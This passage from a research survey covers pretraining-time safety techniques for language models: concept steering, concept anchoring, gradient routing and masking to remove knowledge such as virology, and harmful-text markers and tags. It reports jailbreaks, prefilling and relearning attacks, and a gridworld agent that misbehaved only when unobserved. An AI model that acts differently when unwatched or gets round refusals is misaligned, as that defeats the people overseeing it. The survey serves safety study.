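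The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. By then the network had less visible text and relied more on its own concept predictions. The team had not seen this rise in small models. For mid-training, they added a penalty on correlation between the known concepts and the remainder, and the loss fell.

The corpus also contained too little mathematics and code, slightly over 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion tokens, and the team noticed this only at the end. Finally, the model could not be steered reliably, although steering was one of the main reasons for building it.

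### Steering tests

The team steers towards a concept by adding its vector to the network's internal vectors at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. They adjust the strength so that every concept has the same maximum effect on any token's score. To suppress a concept, they subtract its vector and lower the scores of the tokens it promotes. Simply subtracting the concept's contribution to the scores has side effects. For example, doing this with a concept for academic publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely.

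*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. For example, the unsteered model continued a neutral prompt beginning "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games. A Mistral model rated each of the 2,000 outputs for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The average concept score with steering was still below 1, the score for a concept that is present but weak on the 0-to-2 scale that Madsen and colleagues describe for such tests.

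Madsen and colleagues used 72 randomly chosen concepts to compare steering with asking for the concept in the prompt, a comparison Nguyen did not make. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept named and described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
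| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Steering also worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The team attributes this to the absence of injected vectors during pretraining.

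They therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training, using about 400 million tokens of text with labels on individual tokens. In these phases they injected a concept's vector and added two losses, one rewarding the model for activating the concept and the other for giving more probability to words typical of it. In a comparison of two 10-billion-token runs, the steering phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results nearly unchanged. Most of that gain was in quality, while the concept score had already risen from 1.072 to 1.208 in the run without steering phases, so ordinary training on better data accounted for much of the improvement.

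After the full mid-training, steering's combined score was 1.148, still slightly below the score for prompting the pretrained model. Prompting might well score higher with the mid-trained model, but Madsen and colleagues don't report that score. These scores don't establish that steering is better than prompting at eliciting a concept, though it has uses that prompting lacks, such as suppressing a concept that a user's prompt calls for.

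An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested whether setting concept activations to chosen values would correct the model's errors. It concludes that methods of this kind cannot correct such errors. The study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, though only about 8 per cent are.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tested steering on prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The company suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied in the activations associated with the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that produced harmful responses fell from 80 to 29 per cent. Guide Labs reports that this reduction was larger than the one from training a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples, but Llama is a different model with different pretraining. The post gives no results for harmless prompts, which the copied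 activations might also cause the model to refuse. The intervention doesn't give the model a disposition to refuse, because the weights are unchanged and the model produces harmful answers again once the intervention stops.

### After post-training

Finally, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, using conversations that Atlas had also labelled. The resulting assistant averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for Llama 2, 37.4 for DeepSeek, and 51.7 to 55.4 for three newer models.

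Concept contribution and concept alignment rose slightly, but the independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86, higher than after pretraining. Madsen and colleagues had kept the penalty on overlap and don't know why the loss rose. They suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in neighbouring passages of a document, because a question and its answer can be about different things. More overlap makes it harder to tell which concept is responsible for an output. The team reports no steering tests on the assistant, so it is unknown whether the concepts still control its behaviour as they did in the mid-trained model.

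## Reserving a direction or a set of weights for a chosen concept

Guide Labs had Steerling-8B learn a vector for each of its 33,000 concepts, but could not reliably steer the pretrained model with them. A developer who cares about only a few concepts, such as deception or virology, can instead choose before training where the network will represent each one. Sparse Concept Anchoring does this with a loss that pulls labelled examples towards a fixed direction. Gradient routing uses the labels to restrict which weights an example may change. Either way, developers can later try to remove a concept by deleting the direction or weights reserved for it, so the experiments mostly measure how cleanly a concept can be removed and how much its removal harms the model's other performance.

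### Anchoring the colour red

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested anchoring on a tiny autoencoder. Its input is a colour, given as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. An encoder turns the colour into a vector z of four numbers, and a decoder is trained to recover the colour from z.

The network first divides z by its length:

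ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every colour is then a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product ẑ_i · ẑ_j of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

A second term spreads the points out:

L_sep = average of (ẑ_i · ẑ_j)^100 over all pairs in a batch

The large exponent means only near-duplicates push each other apart. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 to the average, while one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003.

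The third term is the anchor, and it applies only to examples with the label *red*:

L_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of the other two terms. In the four-dimensional model described below, another term pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two dimensions, using about 108 more labels. This term isn't needed to suppress red, but it arranged the hues as a colour wheel. Only the reconstruction error and the spreading term affected unlabelled examples.

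Each model received about 83 *red* labels among 96,064 training samples, or 0.09 per cent. The labels were deliberately unreliable. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, pure red received its label only about half the time, and nearby colours sometimes received it too. Colours close to pure red are rare in a random sample, so the 0.09 per cent figure doesn't show that labelling one in a thousand examples of a concept would be enough.

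### Why the expected error is 0.25

To suppress red in the trained model, Fraser and Wielopolski removed the part of each vector that lies along v:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

Pure red sits at about (1, 0, 0, 0), so this leaves a vector of zeros. The decoder's output then depends only on its own built-in constants. If these happen to produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), is

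⅓ · [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25

The measured error rose from 0.000 to 0.284, while lime and purple stayed at 0.000. The 0.25 that Fraser and Wielopolski call a theoretical bound is a prediction that assumes the decoder produces middle grey. Their decoder produced a darker grey, and a uniform grey with a brightness of about 0.085 would give the measured error.

The error for other colours should increase with their similarity to red. The removed part has a length equal to the colour's cosine with v, so the squared error should grow roughly with the square of that cosine. An orange with a cosine of 0.7 would have about half of red's error. The measured errors followed this pattern closely (R² = 0.99).

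### Why deleting the weights damaged cyan

Suppression can be switched off again. For permanent removal, Fraser and Wielopolski set to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first of the four numbers. This raised the error for red by 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan by 0.34.

The anchor did nothing to keep cyan, the opposite of red, off red's axis. The model apparently placed cyan near (−1, 0, 0, 0), at the other end of the same dimension, so deleting that dimension erased both colours. The suppression formula as written would also have erased cyan, but suppression did not erase it, so the software probably removed only positive components.

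The expected error also differs. The network divides z by its length after the deletion, which scales up the small numbers that remain. If z for red is (5.0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1), deletion leaves (0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which becomes (0, 0.41, −0.82, 0.41). The decoder treats this as an ordinary but arbitrary colour. For a colour drawn at random, the expected error against pure red is one third, close to the measured value.

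To reserve the dimension for red alone, Fraser and Wielopolski added two terms that push every sample away from it:

L_repel = max(0, ẑ · v) and ẑ_1²

The first acts on anything within 90 degrees of v, the second acts on both ends of the axis, and neither needs labels. The repelling terms were strong early in training to clear the dimension, and the anchor dominated later. In the resulting model, deleting the weights raised the error on red to 0.343 and left the error on cyan at 0.00.

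This model also had a fifth dimension, a different arrangement of layers and no separate pull on vivid colours. The extra dimension probably matters, because colours vary in three independent ways and already need all four dimensions of the original sphere. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the repelling terms would have been enough on their own.

These results also come from selected models. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks from different random starting weights, shortlisted those with the best combinations of scores and reported the one whose intervention was most selective. They measured selectivity by how well similarity to red predicted the error (R²). Suppression was reliably selective across runs (R² = 0.95 ± 0.02), but deletion was less reliable (0.86 ± 0.15).

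### From colours to language

Pure red is an unusually easy case because the network has nothing else to represent about it, so its vector can coincide with v. A sentence about enzymes has a grammar, a tone and a next word to predict as well as a topic. Pulling its representation all the way to a *biology* vector would erase this other information, which the model needs. With a weaker pull, the model could still store a second copy of the concept in other directions, and deletion would miss that copy.

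Fraser and Wielopolski say the next step is to try transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They propose labelling whole passages and pulling weakly on every token. They also say information might bypass the anchored layer, since each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector that later layers can read directly.

The project has since anchored red in a small transformer that learns equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each label applied to a whole equation, and about 0.12 per cent of equations had one. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the accuracy of models without an anchor. But pulling every position equally towards the red direction also aligned the plus sign, the equals sign and the second colour with it. Concentrating the pull on the positions already closest to that direction reduced this problem. The experiment did not yet include suppressing or deleting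 red.

z0u's project page, *SCA2*, describes plans to move on to small language models and then to safety targets, with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the leading candidate. It also presents as a distinctive advantage that developers can calculate limits on the side effects of deletion before carrying it out. The geometry determines how far each representation moves, but the change in output depends on the layers that read the representation, and in a language model many complicated layers can come after the anchored one.

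### Routing gradients to a chosen place

One experiment in *Gradient Routing* produced something very close to an anchored concept without adding a term to the loss. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model on educational web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first entry of the running vector in layers 6 to 18.

After training, "California" was the word whose output vector aligned best with that entry. Apart from spelling variants, the next best were "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", none of which the researchers had routed. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California, although the only evidence for this is sample continuations.

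The spread from one word to related words is useful because developers can rarely label every example of a concept. Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". They propose that routing labelled examples creates features in the reserved place, and that because these features also help to predict related text, the network is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

Their first attempts at removal also made the model much worse at other stories. In a model with 28 million parameters, they routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then deleted the neurons. When some of these stories had no label, this removed more of the model's knowledge of forests and trees than filtering out the labelled stories did, but the loss on other stories rose with the amount of data they routed.

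In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. Brief further training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage to general performance. After the researchers had also retrained the model on two virology documents, its loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

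### Selective gradient masking on two blocks of weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less damaging version called selective gradient masking. It reserves one attention head and a few dozen neurons in every layer. Each training example follows one of three rules:

| Label | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved only |
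| Not biology | General only | General only |
| None | All | All |

Suppose a network has just two blocks of weights, one general and one reserved for biology. In the sentence about the enzyme, the general block contributes g to the score for "degrees", the reserved block contributes r, and the ideal total is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − g − r)², the gradient for each contribution is the same size as the remaining error. Both contributions start at 0, and each step changes a contribution by half of the error.

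The first example has the label *biology*. The error is 1, so ordinary training would raise both r and g to 0.5. Selective masking calculates both gradients but sets the general block's to zero, so r rises to 0.5 and g stays at 0. A second labelled example raises r to 0.75.

Now suppose the network is trained on the same fact in an unlabelled document. This updates both blocks, but the remaining error is only 0.25, so each block's contribution rises by 0.125. If the developers then delete the reserved block, a score of 0.125 remains.

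Data filtering would have removed the two labelled examples. The error on the unlabelled one would then have been 1, raising g to 0.5. In this example, masking leaves a quarter as much of the unwanted knowledge as filtering does, because the reserved block had already learned most of it.

Training switches off the reserved block during predictions on examples labelled *not biology*. The general block therefore learns to work without it, so deleting the reserved block does less damage to what the model has learned about other subjects.

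The earlier version blocked gradients at the network's activations, which also changed the updates to earlier layers and still let labelled examples alter some general weights. Shilov and colleagues calculate the gradients normally and block them only at the weights.

### When labels are missing or wrong

Shilov and colleagues wanted exact control over the labels, so they trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved weights for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

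When a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model after deletion was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage was at most 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from every Spanish story the filter misses.

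Shilov and colleagues also varied the share of English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish was not labelled as such, masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, and the difference was largest when 40 to 80 per cent of the Spanish was labelled correctly. But the masked model was also worse at English across most combinations of errors, and when all the Spanish was labelled correctly, masking had no advantage in removal to offset this.

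The measured gradients partly support absorption. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did. But both languages changed the general weights by similar amounts, so update size doesn't fully explain the low leakage. Two languages share little vocabulary, so they are also easier to separate than two scientific subjects.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

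The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A classifier assigned one topic to each article, and articles labelled as biology contained 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Many articles on other topics also contain some biology, so the labels were incomplete even without deliberate errors.

Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. All methods used the same amount of computation. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each result. A high figure means successful removal in the biology column and lost performance in the others.

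| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology. It preserved more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter did.

Masking loses 5 per cent in general knowledge compared with an ordinary model, but it loses more compared with filtering, because a filtered model uses the freed training time on other subjects and ends up better at them than an ordinary model. By these figures, the masked model performs like an ordinary one trained with 0.95 times the computation, and the weakly filtered model performs like one trained with 1.10 times, so masking is about 14 per cent behind weak filtering.

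Another drawback arises if developers want to use the model's knowledge of biology before deleting it, for example in a version for vetted researchers. Even before the reserved weights were deleted, an ordinary model could have matched the masked model's performance on biology with 85 per cent less computation. The masked model evidently learned very inefficiently because it had to store what it learned from labelled biology in a few neurons. A looser version, which reserved more neurons and let biology update some shared weights, reduced this difference to 30 per cent. Deletion was less effective in the looser version, however. Afterwards, an ordinary model could have matched its performance on biology with 88 per cent less computation, compared with 99 per cent for the stricter version.

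### How quickly the knowledge returns

A little further training can restore knowledge that a model appears to lack. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the ordinary model's original biology loss.

RMU is a method that disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject. A model treated with it recovered after 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350, or 92 million tokens.

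The masked model may have recovered more slowly only because it was worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models that had the same general performance, masking was about as resistant as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. On this evidence, masking is about as resistant as filtering and much more resistant than removal after training.

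### Larger models and more than one concept

Models with 64 and 254 million parameters are tiny by current standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to 5 billion parameters with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each chosen subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Developers can then switch modules on or off for different users.

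The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, and it needed one training run instead of five. A simpler method, which trains one model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject, also closely matched the separate models. There is therefore little need for routing when labels are complete, although GRAM's modules worked better than the extra weights when several were on at once.

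Routing had a clear advantage when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data. They measured removal by the share of the ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on the removed subject. This was 60 per cent for GRAM and 85 per cent for both alternatives, so even GRAM left much of the knowledge in place. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the results for Wikipedia biology, because Shilov and colleagues converted losses into computation using models of several sizes.

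Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with complete labels. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and with both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. They suggest that small models learn mainly general features of language, which they can learn just as well from ordinary text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was off the trend.

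They also tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that a more determined effort would restore part of the knowledge. They did not test whether the separation survives post-training.

Giving each concept its own set of weights becomes impractical when there are millions of concepts. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in every layer. Two articles share only 1.25 neurons from this pool on average. Another 500 neurons were active for all articles. The article's title determines which neurons it gets, so nobody has to annotate the text.

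An article's own neurons learn its unique facts before the shared neurons do, because fewer other articles interfere with them. When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's combination of neurons with that of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of retraining without the article. Unlike GRAM, which removes a subject wherever it appears, this method removes what a particular source contributed.

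### What each method needs and guarantees

Anchoring seems to need far fewer labels than routing, but the experiments are too different for a fair comparison. Anchoring used 83 labels to fix the position of one colour in a four-dimensional space. Shilov and colleagues labelled every article that their classifier assigned to biology, because the general weights can learn the subject from any article left unlabelled. But routing 20 common tokens, which a simple text search can find, was enough to isolate some knowledge of virology. No one has yet compared anchoring and routing on the same model and concept.

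The methods also fail in different ways. The anchor only pulls the concept towards the chosen direction, and the task loss can pull it elsewhere, so developers have to check where the concept ended up. If it is in the right place, they know which direction to suppress. But the earlier layers that recognise the concept remain intact, and the model might quickly learn to send the information by another route. Fraser and Wielopolski did not test relearning, but they warn that unusually small values before the division by length could reveal which concept was deleted.

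With selective masking, a *biology* example cannot directly change the general weights, apart from small components such as normalisation layers. This holds by construction, however well the network learns. Masking limits where the knowledge comes from, but the finished model may still have the capability, because it can learn biology in its general weights from unlabelled text or by inferring it from chemistry. Filtering has the same weakness, and neither method helps if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

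There is no evidence that either method saves data. Masking made general learning slightly less efficient and learning biology much less efficient. Fraser and Wielopolski did not measure data efficiency.

### Removing a capability is not instilling a value

Knowing less virology makes a model less able to help make a weapon, but doesn't make it less willing. The experiment that comes closest to shaping a disposition is in *Gradient Routing* and uses a small game. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and can end the game at a diamond, which the researchers want, or at a ghost, which they don't. The training software can identify the final square in only some games, and the agent can see which squares are being observed.

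An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when it was observed and to head for a nearby ghost when it was not. Cloud and colleagues then trained a network with one module for each destination. When the software could identify the final square, they updated only the matching module. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much observation.

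The network had learned both behaviours, and the researchers obtained the one they wanted by switching the other off. As they point out, this works only if the remaining part behaves coherently on its own. Removing a language model's features for deception may not leave it honest, and might also stop it from noticing when someone is deceiving it.

The SCA2 project plans a small test of this last problem. It will suppress a concept in the colour transformer and check whether the model can still classify an equation such as "red + blue = purple" as true when it can no longer complete one. This would be a simple analogue of recognising a behaviour without being able to produce it. The test would not show how a model behaves when it can do both, nor would it address the objection that training on a model's internals may make them less trustworthy as evidence.

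## Text labelled as good or harmful

Filtering and selective masking are meant to keep harmful knowledge out of the finished model. Developers can instead leave harmful text in the corpus and label it, so that the model learns it as a separate kind of text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this idea on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

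### A marker before every sentence

In their method, conditional training, a scorer first rates each segment of a document, which is a sentence of prose or a line of code. If the score reaches a threshold, the software puts a "good" marker before the segment, and otherwise a "bad" one. In a forum post, "Thanks for the recipe" would follow a good marker, and "Only an idiot uses margarine" would follow a bad one. With c_i for the marker and x_i for the segment, the loss is

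L = −log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …)

The training loss includes the markers, so the model learns to predict them as well as to use them as context. Developers start with the good marker when they generate text. Marking each segment worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

Korbak and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, each with its own scorer. A classifier estimated how likely a sentence was to be toxic, a detector counted personal details such as names and email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language. They also tried other ways of using the same scores:

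- Filtering discards the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest, so that the number of training tokens stays the same.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scored segments.
- Two methods from reinforcement learning give better-scored text more weight in the loss.

Text from the ordinary model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the conditionally trained model. Filtering ranked first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but helped little on the other two tasks, and the weighting methods helped little on any of them.

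Another language model then wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall, although unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal details. Every method's scores worsened from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

The scorers that labelled the training text also graded the output, which weakens these results. A model that had learned to write insults the scorers miss would have received a good grade.

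The effect on capability depended on the task. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched it on GLUE, but fell behind on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Filtering was the only method that caught up with ordinary training on HumanEval, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts per problem. These results don't suggest that marking text saves data, since at best models learned general skills about as well from marked text as from unmarked text.

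### Adding the markers late

Korbak and colleagues also trained models without markers for the first 50 or 90 per cent of training and added them only for the remainder. On personal details, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the last half and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. The model with markers throughout took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to reach the misalignment score that a model with late markers had after one.

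This test was generous to late labelling, because fine-tuning usually takes up far less than a tenth of training. But the models given late labels were also trained on fewer of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of early labels from the effect of more labels.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with several other changes when training models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain its context and risks. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The team turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about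 why such requests are wrong.

They also inserted a harmfulness tag at a random 5 per cent of positions in unsafe text, and never in safe text. The model learned to predict this tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag is a running estimate of whether the text is harmful.

The decoding method SafeBeam uses this estimate. It keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by one token, and checks how likely the tag is to come next. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most probable as text, and ranks the other two by their ordinary probability. Because the rule is relative, two candidates remain after this step even if all four are harmful.

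### How much the tag contributes

Before post-training, the ordinary model complied with 44 per cent of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 11 per cent. After post-training that included refusals, all the models had low compliance rates. The differences reappeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

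| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after training on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The last step is the largest, but it doesn't isolate the tag's effect because it also adds the harmful text that carries the tags and, apparently, SafeBeam. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

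A model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning answered about 30 per cent of harmful requests after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be present during pretraining. However, they describe this model as having had standard pretraining, which may have lacked the rewritten text and refusals as well as the tags. It is fairer to compare how much the tags lowered each model's rate. Tags in fine-tuning lowered it from 38.8 to about 30 per cent, or by less than a quarter, while tags in pretraining lowered it from 20 to about 8 per cent, or by more than half.

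In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same changes at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 or 60 per cent of it, or never. The models trained only on safe text until the changes began. With SafeBeam, the earliest start gave the lowest rate of harmful answers, both before post-training and after the mathematics training. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started at 20 or 60 per cent, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe text. Models that started earlier saw more safety data, but quantity alone can't explain the pattern, because more data did not consistently make them safer.

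Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe web text. The probes did best on the model trained with tags from the start. Since the tags mark harmful text, this result is weak evidence that the representations changed more broadly.

### Judgements placed after the text

Li and colleagues object that a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful passage it should mark. They used a small safety classifier to judge each stretch of about 100 words and inserted the verdict directly after it, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They ended the document after any unsafe verdict. They also post-trained the model on answers in the same format, so it judges its own answer as it writes and stops after an unsafe verdict.

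The most useful control is a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training. It recognised 80 per cent of unsafe responses, against 91 per cent for the model also trained on verdicts in pretraining, although a slightly higher share of the responses it flagged were unsafe (98 against 95 per cent). Under further training on harmful answers, it also stopped judging its own responses earlier than the other model did. Pretraining with verdicts gave the lowest rate of successful attacks at all four sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

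This protection depends on who controls the model. In the main tests, the provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into any further training and prompted the model to begin its answer with a verdict. With these measures, the model complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests after training on harmful answers, compared with 79.5 per cent without them. Even training on harmless data raised the rate from zero to about 21 per cent when the measures were absent.

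### Reflections in the first person

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give the model a point of view rather than verdicts on text. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and power. They then had a language model read part of a document and write a short first-person reflection on it based on those articles. They inserted these reflections, about 53 tokens each, into a tenth of the documents. Maini and colleagues' classifier rated half of the annotated text as harmful.

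In the previous experiments, labelling earlier also meant using more labels. Minder and colleagues avoided this by training one 3-billion-parameter model on reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in the final stage. They also trained a third model without reflections and a fourth that did not learn from the harmful documents. All four models had the same post-training.

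Early reflections made a large difference on moral dilemmas in which one option was risky, for example deceptive or power-seeking. The model with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. Neither late reflections nor filtering improved on ordinary training. But late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

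The advantage on dilemmas was only 2 to 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The dilemmas only measure which of two written options the model assigns a higher probability, so a model could favour the honest option and still deceive someone during a long task.

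Controls at the smaller size suggest that the content of the reflections matters. Models trained with neutral summaries or third-person reflections performed about the same as an ordinarily trained model on questions about the constitution, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Performance was also close to that of ordinary training when the model learned to write the reflections but not to predict the harmful documents, so learning the harmful text along with the commentary seems to have mattered.

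Annotating the text with reflections took about 13,000 hours of processor time, twice the 6,300 hours needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. The ratio would be far smaller for a much larger model trained on the same text.

### Marking harmful text or deleting it

Developers still commonly delete unwanted text from pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data and left the rest of their safety work to post-training.

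One reason to mark harmful text rather than remove it is that a model needs some knowledge of harm to recognise it. In the experiments above by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, models trained only on safe text did worst. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports earlier evidence that models produce less toxic text when it is filtered out of their training data, but are also worse at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) finds that toxic training data gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Such a model is more toxic at first but easier to correct afterwards, unless the share of toxic data becomes too large.

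The other reason is that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li and colleagues showed this with an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where saying what a drug does is acceptable but saying which drug would cause heart failure, for instance, is harmful. They removed every statement of the harmful kind, yet attackers who wrote the first words of the model's answer still got harmful information 31 per cent of the time, because the model had learned to reverse the permitted statements. Removing every mention of dangerous effects prevented this but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 per cent. Adding safety verdicts to the filtered text instead reduced successful attacks to 8 per cent and kept accuracy at 75 per cent.

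Deleting harmful text works better than marking it when the danger lies in knowledge that is hard to acquire. Almost any language model can produce an insult, so removing insults from its training data achieves little. But a model that has learned detailed virology from marked text still has that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens on a dangerous subject works better as models grow, withstands adversarial fine-tuning and doesn't require perfect labels. It also calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because a classifier selects text related to a dangerous capability, not just the text that produces it. Developers could delete the most dangerous technical material and mark the rest.

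### When the model infers the wrong marker

Marking text as good or harmful lets the model make separate predictions for each kind, as web addresses do for different sources. Without a marker, the model has to average over both kinds, just as it averages over the possible sources of an unlabelled prompt. MeCo's models were less likely to produce toxic output when given Wikipedia's address for much the same reason.

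Suppose a model writes a toxic sentence 0.1 per cent of the time after a good marker and 30 per cent of the time after a bad one. With no marker and a neutral prompt, it might assign a 4 per cent probability to the next sentence being the kind marked bad, which makes the overall rate of toxic sentences 1.3 per cent. After a hostile exchange, that probability might rise to 50 per cent and the overall rate to 15 per cent. The model has learned the same things in both cases, and only its estimate of the kind of text differs.

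Supplying the good marker should bring the rate back down to 0.1 per cent. But a model has seen few good sentences that follow a page of abuse, so its predictions are less reliable in that context. If users can type the bad marker, they can request harmful text directly, so developers have to block the marker.

The other methods rely on inference too. SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the tag when its own text is becoming harmful, and Li and colleagues' model has to both give a verdict and get it right. In Minder and colleagues' work, the voice of the reflections serves as the good marker. Models trained on the reflections improved on dilemmas only when the post-training answers used the same voice. When Minder and colleagues replaced the usual chat format with a plain transcript, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, with the largest drop in the models trained on reflections.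 Those models' choices on the dilemmas barely changed, so some of what the reflections taught did not depend on the format.

### Errors and bias in the scorer

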